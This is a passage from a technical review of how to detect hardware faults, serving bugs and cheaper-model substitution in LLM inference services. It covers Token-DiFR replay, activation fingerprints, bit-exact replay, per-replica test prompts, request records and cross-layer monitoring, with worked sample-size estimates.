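Their theoretical analysis uses a stricter rule that would suit rare faults better. It raises an alarm whenever a token appears that was not in the baseline, or a baseline token fails to appear. A tester could check every reply collected over weeks of monitoring for tokens that were not in the baseline. This would cause false alarms, because a token that a healthy model produces once in 1,000 replies will usually be missing from a baseline of 50 replies.

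*Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measures average and extreme behaviour separately. The Tencent team audits vendors that host models with public weights, and the method needs no probabilities from the vendor. One part repeats short requests and measures the average difference from the reference model. The other generates long sequences in separate runs, scores how unlikely each run is under the reference model, and examines the worst runs. Across seven snapshots of vendors' services, the extreme scores differed between services. This design is closer to what is needed to detect an intermittent fault, but the team used only 20 runs per service, and a fault that affected 0.8% of runs would appear in at least one of them only about 15% of the time.

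Short tests also miss parts of the serving stack. Border-input tests use very short prompts and check only the first token of the reply, so a decode fault such as Zhipu's corrupted cache would not have occurred yet. They also could not have found the attention-window bug in Gemma 3, because a one-token prompt has no earlier tokens that the model could fail to attend to. Multiple-choice questions and short factual answers test more of the stack, but they don't test how it handles long conversations or large documents.

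A dishonest provider can also recognize test queries and send them to the genuine model, so testers should make their prompts resemble ordinary traffic. Realistic prompts and replies take many more tokens than the cheapest methods use, so testing would cost more than the published figures.

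## Replaying outputs on a trusted copy of the model

A tester who has the model's weights can check one reply at a time instead of comparing large sets of replies. The tester runs the prompt and reply through a reference implementation to see whether it would have produced the same tokens. Karvonen and colleagues call their version of this *Token-DiFR*, for "divergence from reference". A *provider* serves the model and a *verifier* checks the replies, and both can belong to the same company.

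### Scoring one token

Token-DiFR removes most of the randomness by giving the deployed model and the trusted copy the same seed. Gumbel-Max sampling adds random numbers to the logits, and the shared seed makes these numbers identical for both models. Their outputs can then differ only if their logits or sampling code differ.

The verifier runs the prompt and the provider's whole reply through the model in a single prefill pass, which gives the logits for every position at once. In practice, prefill processes tokens three to five times faster than decode, which the verifier would need to generate its own reply. Each position is also a separate test, because the verifier always predicts the next token from the provider's preceding tokens, even where its own choice would have differed.

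Suppose the text so far is "I'd like a cup of", the temperature is 1, and three tokens pass the filters:

| Token | Verifier's logit | Random number from the seed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 2.00 | −0.30 | 1.70 |
| coffee | 1.50 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| sand | −1.00 | 0.20 | −0.80 |

The verifier would pick "coffee", which has the largest sum. The score is the largest sum minus the sum for the token that the provider returned:

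- "coffee" scores 1.75 − 1.75 = 0;
- "tea" scores 1.75 − 1.70 = 0.05, which rounding could explain;
- "sand" scores 1.75 − (−0.80) = 2.55, which rounding almost certainly couldn't.

If the verifier's own top-k or top-p filter excludes the provider's token, the score is infinite. This occasionally happens in healthy runs when a token lies close to the cutoff, so the verifier *clips* the scores, reducing any above a set maximum to that maximum. Karvonen and colleagues choose the maximum from healthy runs. For Llama 3.1 8B on H200 GPUs, the 99.9th percentile of scores in healthy runs was 0.12 and the 99.999th was 4.28. A maximum of 0.12 would reduce the score for "sand" to little more than twice that for "tea", while a maximum of 4.28 would leave it unchanged.

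The lower maximum works better for quantization, which causes many small disagreements, and the higher one for rare bugs that cause a few large ones. A good choice can reduce the number of tokens needed more than fivefold.

Finally, the verifier averages the clipped scores over a batch of tokens and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold. It sets the threshold using batches from setups it accepts as healthy so that, for instance, only 1% of those batches would raise an alarm.

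### Results by type of fault

Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on 2,000 chat prompts. They ran the models on vLLM in bf16 and introduced one fault at a time. They report that over 98% of tokens match in healthy runs, although the rate for the 30B model was about 97% when the provider used an A100 and the verifier an H200.

Most tokens also match in faulty runs. The match rate was 92% to 93% with 4-bit weights and 76% to 85% with the wrong seed. Even with the wrong seed, most tokens match because the model often assigns one token such a high probability that the random numbers make no difference. A verifier therefore needs to check many tokens, and it gets more information from the size of each disagreement than from a count of matches.

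The table gives the results for the 30B model, the hardest of the three. AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a faulty batch scores higher than a healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Fault | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.978 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 8-bit key-value cache | 0.832 | 0.922 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
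| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.624 | 0.769 |

The paper's abstract highlights the result for 4-bit weights at 300 tokens, which covers all possible thresholds, including ones that would cause constant false alarms. For thresholds with a false-alarm rate below 1%, the AUC was 0.977 at 300 tokens and reached 1.000 at 1,000. By this stricter measure, detecting the 8-bit cache took about 10,000 tokens. That is still a good result for such a small change, since the rank test of Zhu and colleagues mostly missed 8-bit models.

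The temperature error is hard to detect because it rarely changes which token is chosen. In the example above, a temperature of 1.1 would change the sums to 1.67, 1.78 and −0.78, and "coffee" would still be chosen. When the provider and verifier used the same hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the error, even on the 30B model.

A simpler score, *cross-entropy*, did detect the temperature error across mixed hardware. It averages the negative log-probabilities that the verifier gives to the provider's tokens, and needs no shared seed. To detect quantization, it needs roughly five to ten times as many samples as Token-DiFR. A dishonest provider can also evade it by adjusting the temperature until the average matches the expected value. An accidental fault is unlikely to come with such an adjustment, so cross-entropy is more useful for finding faults than for catching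 fraud.

### Faults that affect few tokens or few requests

To imitate a sampler bug, the team made the sampler pick 1% of tokens at random from the k most likely candidates, ignoring their logits, with k set to 2 or 32. Token-DiFR detected both versions on Llama with fairly small batches. On the 30B model across mixed hardware, the average score could not detect the k = 2 bug, and cross-entropy did better on the k = 32 bug.

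The team then set every score below the 99.99th percentile to zero, and the k = 2 bug became perfectly detectable with 10,000 tokens. A healthy run of that length has about one score above this cutoff, while the bug affects about 100 tokens. This fits Donoho and Jin's theory of rare signals. Karvonen and colleagues recommend running several such scores in parallel because each works best on a different kind of fault.

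A bug that affects 1% of tokens is still much easier to find than one that affects 1% of requests, because almost every 500-token reply would contain an affected token. Anthropic's misrouting affected only a small share of requests, and none of these experiments tested a fault limited in that way.

As a rough estimate, suppose a fault affects 0.8% of requests and damages those replies as much as 4-bit weights would. If the replies are about 1,000 tokens long, replay should recognize nearly every affected one with a false-alarm rate of at most 1%. By the earlier calculation for such a symptom, the verifier would need about 1,500 requests, compared with 490,000 benchmark questions. This would cost less than $10 at the few dollars per million tokens that Karvonen and colleagues assume. The estimate is somewhat optimistic because they drew each batch of tokens at random from many replies, and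 tokens within a single reply are less independent.

Replay doesn't require the tester to know the symptom in advance, as a search for Thai characters does. A wrong digit in a sum can score as highly as a foreign character if the reference implementation gave the correct digit a much higher probability.

### Five services that offered Llama 3.1 8B

Sampling at temperature zero uses no random numbers, so a customer can replay replies without a shared seed. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues replayed replies from five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B. They sent each service 2,000 prompts and collected about 500,000 tokens. For comparison, they scored four local versions of the model: bf16, 8-bit weights, an 8-bit cache and 4-bit weights.

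Groq's score fell between those of the bf16 version and the 8-bit cache, which fits the near-bf16 service it advertised. SiliconFlow advertised 8-bit weights, and its score was close to that of the local 8-bit version. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more.

The team inspected the replies and found that Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older format for Llama's chat messages, with an older system prompt. The team thinks this explains much of the difference but did not separate its effect from those of other causes. As with the tests that compare sets of replies, a high score does not show that the answers are worse.

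### Sending evidence along with the text

A slightly wrong calculation usually produces the same token, so tokens reveal little about small errors. *Activation-DiFR*, from the same paper, compares the model's internal values instead. For each checked token, the provider takes the *hidden state*, a list of at least 4,096 numbers in modern LLMs, and compresses it into a few numbers with a random projection. The verifier replays the text, applies the same projection and measures the distance between the two results. Random projections roughly preserve distances, so a large error in the hidden state still produces a large measured distance.

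For the 30B model, two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999, and about 16 were enough for the 8-bit cache. The provider has to modify its engine to record these fingerprints, but it doesn't need to share a seed.

*TOPLOC*, an earlier method, records the positions and values of the 128 largest numbers in the final hidden state and encodes them as a polynomial to save space. Its original version used one fixed threshold for all models, which Karvonen and colleagues say failed to detect small changes such as quantization. With thresholds fitted to each model, TOPLOC detected these changes but needed more data than Activation-DiFR. To detect the 8-bit cache in Llama with an AUC of 0.999, TOPLOC needed 0.63 bytes per token and Activation-DiFR needed 0.31. When the provider ran the 30B model on A100s and the verifier used H200s, TOPLOC needed 32 bytes per token and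 Activation-DiFR needed 7.25.

*LOGIC* (Singh, 2025) describes a method that uses log-probabilities, which many engines can already return. Singh's company, Inference.net, runs models on up to 10,000 GPUs owned by other people, some of whom might secretly run a cheaper model. Each operator returns the log-probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at every position. The verifier recomputes them at ten random positions by default and compares the two sets with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between their cumulative distributions.

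In a test with Llama 3.2 3B, honest operators on two types of GPU had p-values above 0.999. An 8-bit version had a p-value of about 0.15, and a 1B model about 0.006. LOGIC accepts an operator only if the p-value is at least 0.95. This threshold would reject 95% of honest operators if the samples were independent, but the operator and the trusted copy compute almost the same numbers for the same tokens. Because the p-value is therefore not a false-alarm rate, the threshold has to be set from experience with healthy machines.

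The test pools the values, so it would miss a fault that only swapped the probabilities of two tokens. Singh also tracks the correlation between matching values, which should reveal a swap.

| Method | What the provider must supply | Smallest fault detected in the tests | Checks the sampler? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | Text, plus a known seed and sampling method above temperature zero | 8-bit cache; a 0.1 change in temperature on matched setups | Yes |
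| Activation-DiFR | Compressed hidden states, from under 1 to about 30 bytes per token | 8-bit cache | No |
| TOPLOC | The largest values in the final hidden state | 8-bit cache, with more data than Activation-DiFR | No |
| LOGIC | Log-probabilities, 25 to 31 bytes per token | 8-bit weights | No |

The last three methods cannot check the sampler because they only test whether the internal values or probabilities fit the text. A provider could write any text, run the correct model over it and return matching fingerprints. An honest provider with a faulty sampler can also pass. If the sampler drops the most probable token, as Anthropic's did, the model still processes the wrong token correctly, so every fingerprint matches.

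Singh claims that TOPLOC checks only the prefill phase, so an operator could process the prompt with the right model and generate the reply with a cheaper one. But according to Karvonen and colleagues, TOPLOC's verifier replays the provider's output and compares the values computed for it, which would expose the cheaper model.

Singh calls LOGIC "production-ready and battle-tested" but reports results only from controlled tests and gives no count of faults or false alarms in ordinary service. Singh also lists GPU defects among the causes of "legitimate numerical drift" and suggests rechecking suspicious operators before judging them. This approach is fair to an honest operator with a bad chip, but an operator looking for bad chips would want to investigate the same drift.

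### Replaying to the last bit

All these methods need thresholds because healthy machines round differently. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that a verifier can reproduce the rounding exactly if the provider records:

- the model of GPU;
- the exact weights;
- the way the provider split the model across chips;
- the versions of all software and custom kernels;
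- the batch size at each step.

When Cankaya fixed these conditions, repeated runs on unmodified engines gave bit-for-bit identical results, even on different GPUs of the same model. Results depended on the number of other requests in the batch but not on their content. The exceptions were some integer-quantized models whose kernels used *atomic additions*, which add partial results in whatever order they arrive.

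The verifier doesn't need the same GPU. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates the rounding of four Nvidia GPUs. The program reproduced all 71 million intermediate values for an attention block of Qwen3 4B with a 4,000-token input.

Each exact replay check either passes or fails, so the method needs as few requests as the ideal symptom check. Cankaya calculates that if 0.1% of records had a problem, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one of them.

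Cankaya aims to let rival countries verify agreements about AI, but the method should also work for detecting hardware faults. If the records are complete and the kernels use no atomic additions, ordinary rounding can't explain a mismatch, so a chip must have computed something wrongly in either the original run or the replay. SDCHunter applies the same principle when it replays training jobs.

Batch size is the only item on the list that changes from step to step, and batch-invariant kernels remove the need to record it. These kernels slowed other engines considerably, but Cankaya says DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for the ones it built for its V4 models.

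Without such records, the verifier has to tolerate every difference between acceptable setups. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) examined this tolerance in a related task, checking whether somebody has tampered with a quantized weight file. It found that changes to between 0.02% and 0.2% of the weights could go undetected, depending on how many computing environments the verifier had to allow. One compiler setting made the tested platforms produce identical files, so the verifier could compare them exactly.

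### Faults that both sides share

Replay compares the provider's calculation with the verifier's, so it misses a fault that affects both in the same way. A verifier that ran the same version of vLLM as the provider would have repeated the attention-window bug in Gemma 3, matched the provider's tokens and reported no fault. A badly converted weight file would also pass if both sides loaded it.

Other faults, such as a defective chip, a misrouted request or a late write into another customer's cache, are unlikely to corrupt both the provider's calculation and the verifier's. The verifier's single prefill pass reduces the chance further, because it uses different kernels from decode and builds a fresh cache. Whether the replay can detect a fault in prompt handling depends on where it starts. A verifier that tokenizes the customer's text itself can notice a missing start-of-text marker, but one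 that copies the provider's tokens can't.

A verifier that uses the same hardware and software as the provider encounters less harmless variation in outputs, so it can detect smaller faults, but it also shares more of the provider's bugs. Exact replay, the extreme case, would be excellent at finding a bad chip but would miss a bug in the recorded software because it would reproduce the bug's effects bit for bit.

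The obvious remedy is to use an independent engine. For the two 8B models, about 99% of tokens matched whether the provider used vLLM or Hugging Face's Transformers library. For the 30B model, only 95% matched between the engines, compared with 99.9% between two identical vLLM setups. Karvonen and colleagues left the Transformers runs out of their main baseline because those runs diverged about as much as runs with an 8-bit cache. They could not tell whether the model's design or the software caused the divergence. If either engine has a bug, treating the gap as normal variation would hide it, so an operator should find the cause before widening the threshold.

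The sampler is the easiest part to duplicate because its core is usually a few dozen lines of code. A verifier with a separately written, exact top-k filter could probably have caught Anthropic's bug. A verifier that used the same approximate operation might have repeated the error, or missed it because the batch size was different.

### What customers can check without the provider's help

A customer with ordinary API access can replay temperature-zero replies from models with public weights. This can reveal wrong weights, heavy quantization or a wrong prompt format, but it is a weak test of sampling at higher temperatures, where most of the random-number code and filters matter. A dishonest provider could also run the proper model only for temperature-zero requests. Customers can use cross-entropy at other temperatures if they know the sampling settings, and a LOGIC-style comparison if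 the API returns log-probabilities.

For a full check at higher temperatures, the provider has to accept a seed for each request and disclose how it turns the seed into random numbers. vLLM does both. Activation fingerprints and exact replay need either changes to the engine or records that customers don't have. With speculative decoding, the verifier must also know whether the main model accepted, replaced or added each token. Karvonen and colleagues outlined a way to record this but did not test it.

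Closed models are the biggest obstacle, because every method described so far requires the weights. A closed model's operator can replay its own traffic, including the long conversations and busy periods that outside tests rarely cover, but its customers can't. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version of Karvonen and colleagues' paper describes Token-DiFR specifically as a method for open-weight models.

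Cryptographic proofs could in principle let a provider show that it ran the agreed calculation without revealing the weights, but they have been far too slow for routine use. One system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token reply would take about 18 days.

Newer methods save time by checking less. *IMMACULATE* (2026) audits selected requests and measures how far each calculation is from an ideal full-precision run. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports a proving time of 98.6 milliseconds and a detection rate of 96%, compared with 83% for TOPLOC, but it does not prove the whole calculation correct. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which checks a sample of a model's layers, warns that such methods can miss errors in the parts they don't check. It also distinguishes proof of what ran from evidence of quality. If the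 agreed calculation contains a bug, as vLLM's Gemma 3 code did, a provider could prove that it ran the calculation correctly and still serve bad answers.

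## What monitoring across the layers would require

An operator can find out which chips produced a reply, which software they ran and whether another machine computes the same answer. *Cross-layer monitoring* combines this information so that engineers can trace a bad answer to its cause. Recent studies suggest that few organizations do this.

### Layers that teams watch separately

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4) describes practitioners' problems with monitoring AI systems in use. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025 and reviewed 87 papers, and the report sorts statements from both into six kinds of monitoring. Operational monitoring, which covers infrastructure, received less attention than most of the others. The main barrier there was fragmented logging. The parts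 of a large service run separately and keep separate logs, which engineers find hard to combine.

Silent hardware faults do not fit neatly into these categories. Operational monitoring checks whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure, and the practitioners' examples concern speed and downtime. Functionality monitoring checks whether the system still works as intended. If a chip returns wrong numbers at normal speed, the fault is in the infrastructure but appears in the system's answers, so two teams could each assume that the other was watching for it.

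The NIST figures reflect what people discussed and don't measure how often anything fails. The quotations come from notes rather than recordings. Attendance at the three workshops adds up to 216, but the report gives a total of over 250.

Naveed and colleagues found a similar imbalance in their 94 sources. They divided a production system into five layers: data preparation, inference, agents, serving infrastructure and the surrounding application. Serving infrastructure received the least attention. Eight sources covered four of the layers, and none covered all five. The most common difficulty, reported in 31 sources, was locating a root cause across components, but few offered direct help.

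There is also little evidence that existing monitoring tools work. Of the 78 sources that presented a tool or method, 45 did not formally evaluate it and only nine evaluated it in live production. The review excluded methods without evidence of practical use and could not include operators' unpublished systems, so operators may be doing more than the literature shows.

Sisodia (2026) claims in *AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems* that no existing system connects signals across layers. The evidence is five papers, chosen without stated criteria, and Sisodia's own monitoring tool. The claim is too strong if user feedback counts as a signal, because OpenAI had already linked users' complaints about Codex to the hardware that served their requests.

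One of the five papers presents TRUFFLD, which links events across several of the lower layers. It records events from the inference engine down to the GPU kernels, aligns them in time and reconstructs the chain of calls behind each request. It then uses a statistical model of normal behaviour to flag unusual steps. TRUFFLD was built to explain why inference is slow or failing, so it would probably miss a chip that returned a wrong number on time.

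### Records that nobody connects to alerts

Teams often have the information they need but don't use it when something goes wrong. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups in which 37 people from six organizations described how they had investigated real incidents. The participants worked in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce.

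In six of the seven sessions, teams tracked changes in their models' predictions. Many also kept versions of their code and configurations, but their alerts did not use these records. One participant said of the version history that "no one goes ahead and automatically correlates it". That team had spent two weeks tracing a rise in false positives to a configuration change several stages earlier. Another team had a graph of how data moved through its system and quickly found the filter that was discarding samples.

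Participants in four sessions described monitoring gaps at the boundaries between subsystems, which were often run by different teams. A serving stack has many such boundaries, because separate teams may run the router, the engine and the chips. The comparison is indirect because the cases they described involved predictive models rather than LLMs.

### Repairs that cross layers

*Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 72,550 repair tickets from four years of operating an AI training platform. It distinguishes four layers: hardware, firmware, the management software that diagnoses faults, and the orchestration software that removes machines from service and returns them. About 49% of the tickets involved more than one layer. The 528 tickets that involved all four took an average of 36.5 days to resolve,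 compared with 5.5 days for tickets confined to one layer.

This does not prove that crossing layers makes a fault harder to repair. Kulkarni and colleagues relied on tags attached to the tickets, and two tags can appear together without one fault having caused the other. The longer a ticket stays open, the more time there is for tags to be added. At least one count also looks wrong, because the paper reports 80,493 tickets for one pair of subsystems, which is more than the total number of tickets.

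The 49% also does not measure how often hardware faults affect a model's answers, because the four layers stop at orchestration. The faults that matter most here are those nobody has observed, such as memory errors that silently corrupt data, and Kulkarni and colleagues point out that these would be missing from the tickets.

In a review of test plans for three generations of hardware, plans with 233 to 459 tests covered only 20% to 25% of the modelled paths by which a fault could spread. Each test checked one layer. In a simulation on the oldest platform, adding a single test that followed a GPU fault through the layers raised coverage from 7 to 14 of the 34 paths.

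### A record for every request

An operator needs a common key to join signals from different layers. Naveed and colleagues recommend shared identifiers that follow a request through every component. In a serving stack, the identifier would point to a record of how the service produced the reply. The table lists the record's main fields and a fault that each would help investigate.

| Field | Example of its use |
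|---|---|
| Router's decision and the group of servers it chose | Claude requests sent to long-context servers |
| Replica and the serial numbers of its chips | A defective accelerator |
| Versions of the engine, compiler and kernels | Claude's top-k bug |
| Number formats of the weights, arithmetic and cache | A replica serving fp16 instead of bf16 |
| Token numbers that entered the model | The missing start marker for Gemma 3 |
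| Sampler settings and random seed | Replaying a reply above temperature zero |
| Batch size at each step and cache blocks used | GLM-5's cache corruption under heavy load |

Each component should record its own identity. If the router recorded the replica for each request instead, a bug that sent a request to the wrong replica could also make the record wrong.

The records need not take much space. Many requests share the same chips, software and number formats, so a short code can stand for the whole configuration. Suppose 125 replicas each complete one request per second, or 10.8 million requests a day. At about 100 bytes per request, the basic records would take roughly 1 GB a day. Adding the token numbers and batch sizes for 1,000-token prompts and replies would take about 10 kilobytes per request, or 108 GB a day. These rough estimates cover only storage, not the work of collecting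 and searching the records.

### Test prompts for every replica

An operator can use the same replica labels to direct its tests to particular replicas. If one replica in a fleet of 125 is faulty and the router spreads requests evenly, the fault affects 0.8% of requests. With the accuracies from the earlier example, 80% for healthy replicas and 60% for the faulty one, a tester who looks only at the overall score needs about 490,000 questions to detect the fault.

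Now suppose the operator sends test questions directly to every replica and scores each one separately. To keep the false-alarm rate for the whole round of 125 tests at 5%, each test can have a rate of only 0.04%. This raises the first normal-distribution value in the sample-size formula from 1.960 to 3.540:

n = [ (3.540·√(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.8416·√(0.6 × 0.4)) / 0.2 ]² ≈ 84

The operator needs 84 questions per replica, or 10,500 in all, about 47 times fewer than with blind testing. A healthy replica gets about 17 of the 84 wrong, and the faulty one about 34. An alarm at 30 wrong answers would detect the fault about 80% of the time. The formula is an approximation. By an exact calculation, the chance that at least one replica in a healthy fleet triggers a false alarm at this cutoff is about 7%.

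Testing each replica directly works better because correct answers from the 124 other replicas no longer dilute the faulty one's mistakes. The operator also doesn't need a separate reference score, since the healthy replicas provide one.

A second round of tests can reduce the number of questions further. The operator could ask each replica 42 questions, then ask 62 new ones only of those with suspiciously low scores, which would be about seven replicas. If the operator looks only for drops in accuracy, this would take around 5,700 questions in total for the same chance of detection.

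If the faulty replica's accuracy were 75% instead of 60%, the test would need about 1,270 questions per replica, or 158,500 in total. That is a lot for a daily test, but far fewer than the 7.9 million needed for a blind test.

Testing each replica could also have helped diagnose Claude's misrouting. If the long-context servers had scored worse than the others on short questions sent to them directly, Anthropic would have known that they were unsuitable for short requests. It could then have used the router's records to count how many short customer requests were going to those servers.

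The operator should mix the test questions into live batches, because some faults appear only under heavy load. Even then, the scores won't reveal a bug that all 125 replicas share.

This test would also miss most defective chips. At the earlier rate of one wrong result in 1,100 hours, a replica with one defective chip would complete about four million requests between errors. Even if each error corrupted 50 replies, a round of 84 questions would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting a corrupted reply.

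### Replaying a sample of live traffic

Replay complements test prompts because it covers the long conversations and busy periods that customers create. An operator might replay one request in 1,000 on a different replica. In the example fleet, that would give about 86 checks per replica per day. It would add at most about 0.1% to the fleet's computing load, because checking a reply takes less computing than generating it.

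The second replica matters because a faulty chip could repeat the same error. Replay on another type of chip can also expose a design flaw that all chips of the original type share, but it requires a looser threshold.

If a fault damages nearly every reply from one replica, checking one in 1,000 replies, or about 86 a day, should reveal it within hours. But if a replica makes one error in every four million requests, an error would occur about once every 46 days, and the same sampling would catch one about once in 125 years. Even if each error spoiled 50 replies, the average wait would be about two and a half years. To catch rare arithmetic errors, an operator has to check the calculations as they happen.

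### Checksums while the model answers

The checksums that ByteDance used in training could require less computation in serving because the weights do not change between requests. The method uses the row totals of each weight matrix, which a training system has to recompute after every update. A serving engine can compute them once, when it loads the model.

For a weight matrix with k rows and n columns, the check increases the arithmetic by a fraction of roughly 1/n + 1/k. With 4,096 rows and columns, that is about 0.05%. The actual overhead would be higher because the chip also has to move more data and run extra code.

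If the engine takes the totals from a trusted copy of the weights, the check can also detect a weight that loaded incorrectly or changed in memory. Quantized formats may need their own alarm thresholds.

Checksums on matrix multiplication would miss many defective chips, because in ByteDance's study most of the defective GPUs first failed in other operations. An operator could repeat a sample of those operations and compare the results. No checksum would have detected Claude's misrouting or a model loaded with the wrong settings, because the chips could have carried out their instructions correctly.

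The engine also needs a rule for what to do after an alarm. Training software can pause and repeat a step, but when a serving engine raises an alarm, the customer may already be reading the reply. Holding back every token until a slower check finishes would noticeably delay replies. A reasonable compromise is to send the reply, check the alarm in the background, and regenerate the answer or notify the customer if the error was real.

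### Screening chips and checking the monitors

Periodic screening is still useful for chips that have not yet produced a noticeable error, although Meta found it slow and ByteDance found that it missed many faults. An operator with good request records can improve on a fixed schedule by testing suspicious replicas first, and can reuse the requests that exposed a problem as test inputs.

The health signals themselves can be wrong or missing. Kulkarni and colleagues injected faults into a new training platform and found several weaknesses in its monitoring:

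- Errors on a network card stayed below the level that the firmware logged. The management software noticed them only because it tracked the error counter separately.
- A fault on a circuit board made some sensors disappear. The health checker examined only sensors that returned readings, so it raised no alarm.
- A coolant leak and an overheating GPU, injected together, produced two separate repair recommendations instead of one diagnosis.
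- A wrongly lowered temperature threshold produced a false critical alert, which the management software accepted without checking the actual temperature.

These were only four experiments on one platform, but they suggest that operators should treat a missing reading as a warning. They also show why operators should inject faults into their own serving stacks. Naveed and colleagues recommend doing this to test monitoring, and measuring how often the system identifies the right component and how long a diagnosis takes. An operator could inject a bad weight, a misrouted request and a corrupted cache block, then check whether its monitoring detects each one and leads engineers to its source.

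### Joining complaints to machines

Complaints are much better evidence when each one includes the identifier of the reply it concerns. Suppose customers complain five times as often about replies from a faulty replica as about those from a healthy one. If one replica in 125 is faulty, total complaints rise by only about 3%. In a batch of 500 complaints, that is about 16 extra, fewer than the typical chance variation of 22.

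Sorting the same 500 complaints by replica would make the fault much easier to spot, because each healthy replica would have about four complaints and the faulty one about 19. The operator should first adjust for the number of requests each replica served. It should also count users instead of messages, because sticky routing could send one unhappy customer's whole conversation to the same machine.

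The same count can be repeated for software builds, number formats and types of chip. Complaints will still mostly reveal faults that customers notice.

### Tracing one wrong answer

A hypothetical case shows how the records fit together. A customer asks for the total of three invoice items of 120, 45 and 35 euros. The reply gives 210 euros instead of 200, and the customer reports the error.

1. **Find the record.** The complaint includes the request identifier. Engineers see that replica 47 produced the reply, and they can look up its eight chips, software build, number formats, sampler settings and seed.
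2. **Replay the reply.** A healthy replica with the same software agrees with every token until the total, where it strongly prefers 200. This makes an ordinary mistake by the model unlikely. If the healthy replica had also chosen 210, engineers would have tried an independent engine before blaming either the model or the software.
3. **Look for similar cases.** In the past week, routine replay flagged about six replies from a typical replica but 31 from replica 47. Other replicas with the same build show no excess. The affected requests come from different customers and used different cache blocks, so a shared cache error is also unlikely.
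4. **Repeat the calculation.** Engineers stop sending customers to replica 47 and run the original request there many times, with the recorded batch sizes. They compare its internal values with those of a healthy replica. The first difference appears in the part of one layer that chip 5 computes.
5. **Confirm the cause.** They move chip 5's share of the work to a spare chip, and the errors stop. Chip 5 then produces the same error in another machine, which rules out the original machine's cables and memory outside the chip.
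6. **Find other affected customers.** The records list every reply that chip 5 helped to produce since its last clean test. The operator can replay those it still has and correct the wrong ones.

Real investigations would often be less conclusive. An intermittent fault might disappear at step 4 because replica 47 is now cooler or less busy. Even then, 31 flagged replies against an expected six would justify keeping the replica out of service.

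### Cost, privacy, secrecy and false alarms

Published costs for the more technical measures vary widely, and several come from training.

| Measure | Published cost | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Checksums and comparison of repeated calculations | 0.86% slowdown | ByteDance training jobs |
| Tags that detect use of the wrong cache page | Under 1% of throughput | Cloudflare's LLM service |
| Replay of suspicious training steps | Under 4% overhead | ByteDance training jobs |
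| Batch-invariant kernels | 34% slower on average with two of three attention kernels | SGLang inference engine |
| Tracing from engine to GPU kernels | "Low", with no figure in Sisodia's review | A multi-node GPU cluster serving Qwen3-8B |

Batch-invariant kernels are the most expensive item and the easiest to do without, because an operator can record batch sizes or tolerate some rounding noise instead. The cheaper measures still need engineers to build and maintain them. Participants in the NIST workshops worried that customers would not pay for monitoring, and that competition rewards companies for moving quickly. Naveed and colleagues found that 30 sources reported unclear responsibilities or missing skills, while only eight mentioned monitoring cost. These counts suggest that a monitoring budget won't help much if no team is responsible for investigating faults, though they don't show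 which problems are more severe.

Privacy is a more serious objection. Prompts can contain medical details, company secrets or private conversations. Removing names from the records is not enough. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that even timestamps and details of an AI agent's activities could help a third party identify a user.

An operator can reduce the privacy risk by storing technical records separately from conversations. It could record the replica, build and settings used for every request, but store the prompt and reply only for a small sample and for replies that users choose to report. Automated replay could run inside the protected system and output only a score and a replica label. Engineers would need permission to read the text. This makes some faults harder to diagnose, as Anthropic found when its privacy rules limited access to conversations, but the operator can still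 find a faulty replica without anyone reading what customers wrote.

Trade secrecy is mainly an obstacle to sharing records outside the company, because details of chips, number formats and batch sizes could reveal how a provider keeps its costs down. It gives the provider no reason not to collect the records for its own use.

False alarms could make the system useless. In the example fleet, routine replay checks about 10,800 replies a day, so if it wrongly flags 1% of healthy ones, engineers face about 108 false alarms daily. They should compare daily counts per replica instead of investigating each flag. False alarms would average about one per replica, so a replica with ten flags would stand out.

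Combining signals can also reduce false positives. A team in the study by Leest and colleagues found that each signal alone produced too many, so it acted only when several changed together. An operator could similarly require replay and a second signal, such as checksums or test scores, to both indicate a fault in a replica before removing it automatically. This rule would miss faults that affect only one signal. For example, a software bug might leave every checksum correct, so a strong result from one test should still prompt an investigation.

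### What outside evaluators would need

Participants in the NIST workshops noted that third-party evaluations are often one-off, and they asked how to build lasting arrangements for external testing. For faults in the serving stack, a label on each reply identifying the replica that produced it would be the most useful change and one of the simplest.

The label could be a random code that reveals nothing about the chips. In the 125-replica example, an evaluator could send questions through the ordinary API and group the answers by label. The router would spread the questions unevenly, so the evaluator would need about 14,000 to give nearly every replica at least 84. That is somewhat more than the 10,500 an operator needs but far below 490,000. Starting a new conversation for each question would avoid sticky routing. The provider could change the codes after each test to make it harder for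 competitors to track the size of its fleet.

A fuller evaluation would require further access:

- a second code for the software build and number formats, with notice when either changes;
- a seed for each request and a description of the sampling method;
- a way to replay replies on a trusted copy of the model, without taking the weights out of the provider's systems;
- scores from the evaluator's own checks on a random sample of live traffic, without the customers' text;
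- summary results from chip screening, including how many chips the provider tested and removed.

The evaluator should choose which requests to check after the provider has finalized its records, so that the provider cannot prepare only those cases. The provider could finalize them by publishing a cryptographic hash of each day's records, which would reveal later changes without disclosing the contents. The hash would not prove that the provider recorded the right chip, so the evaluator would still need to inspect how the system creates its records.

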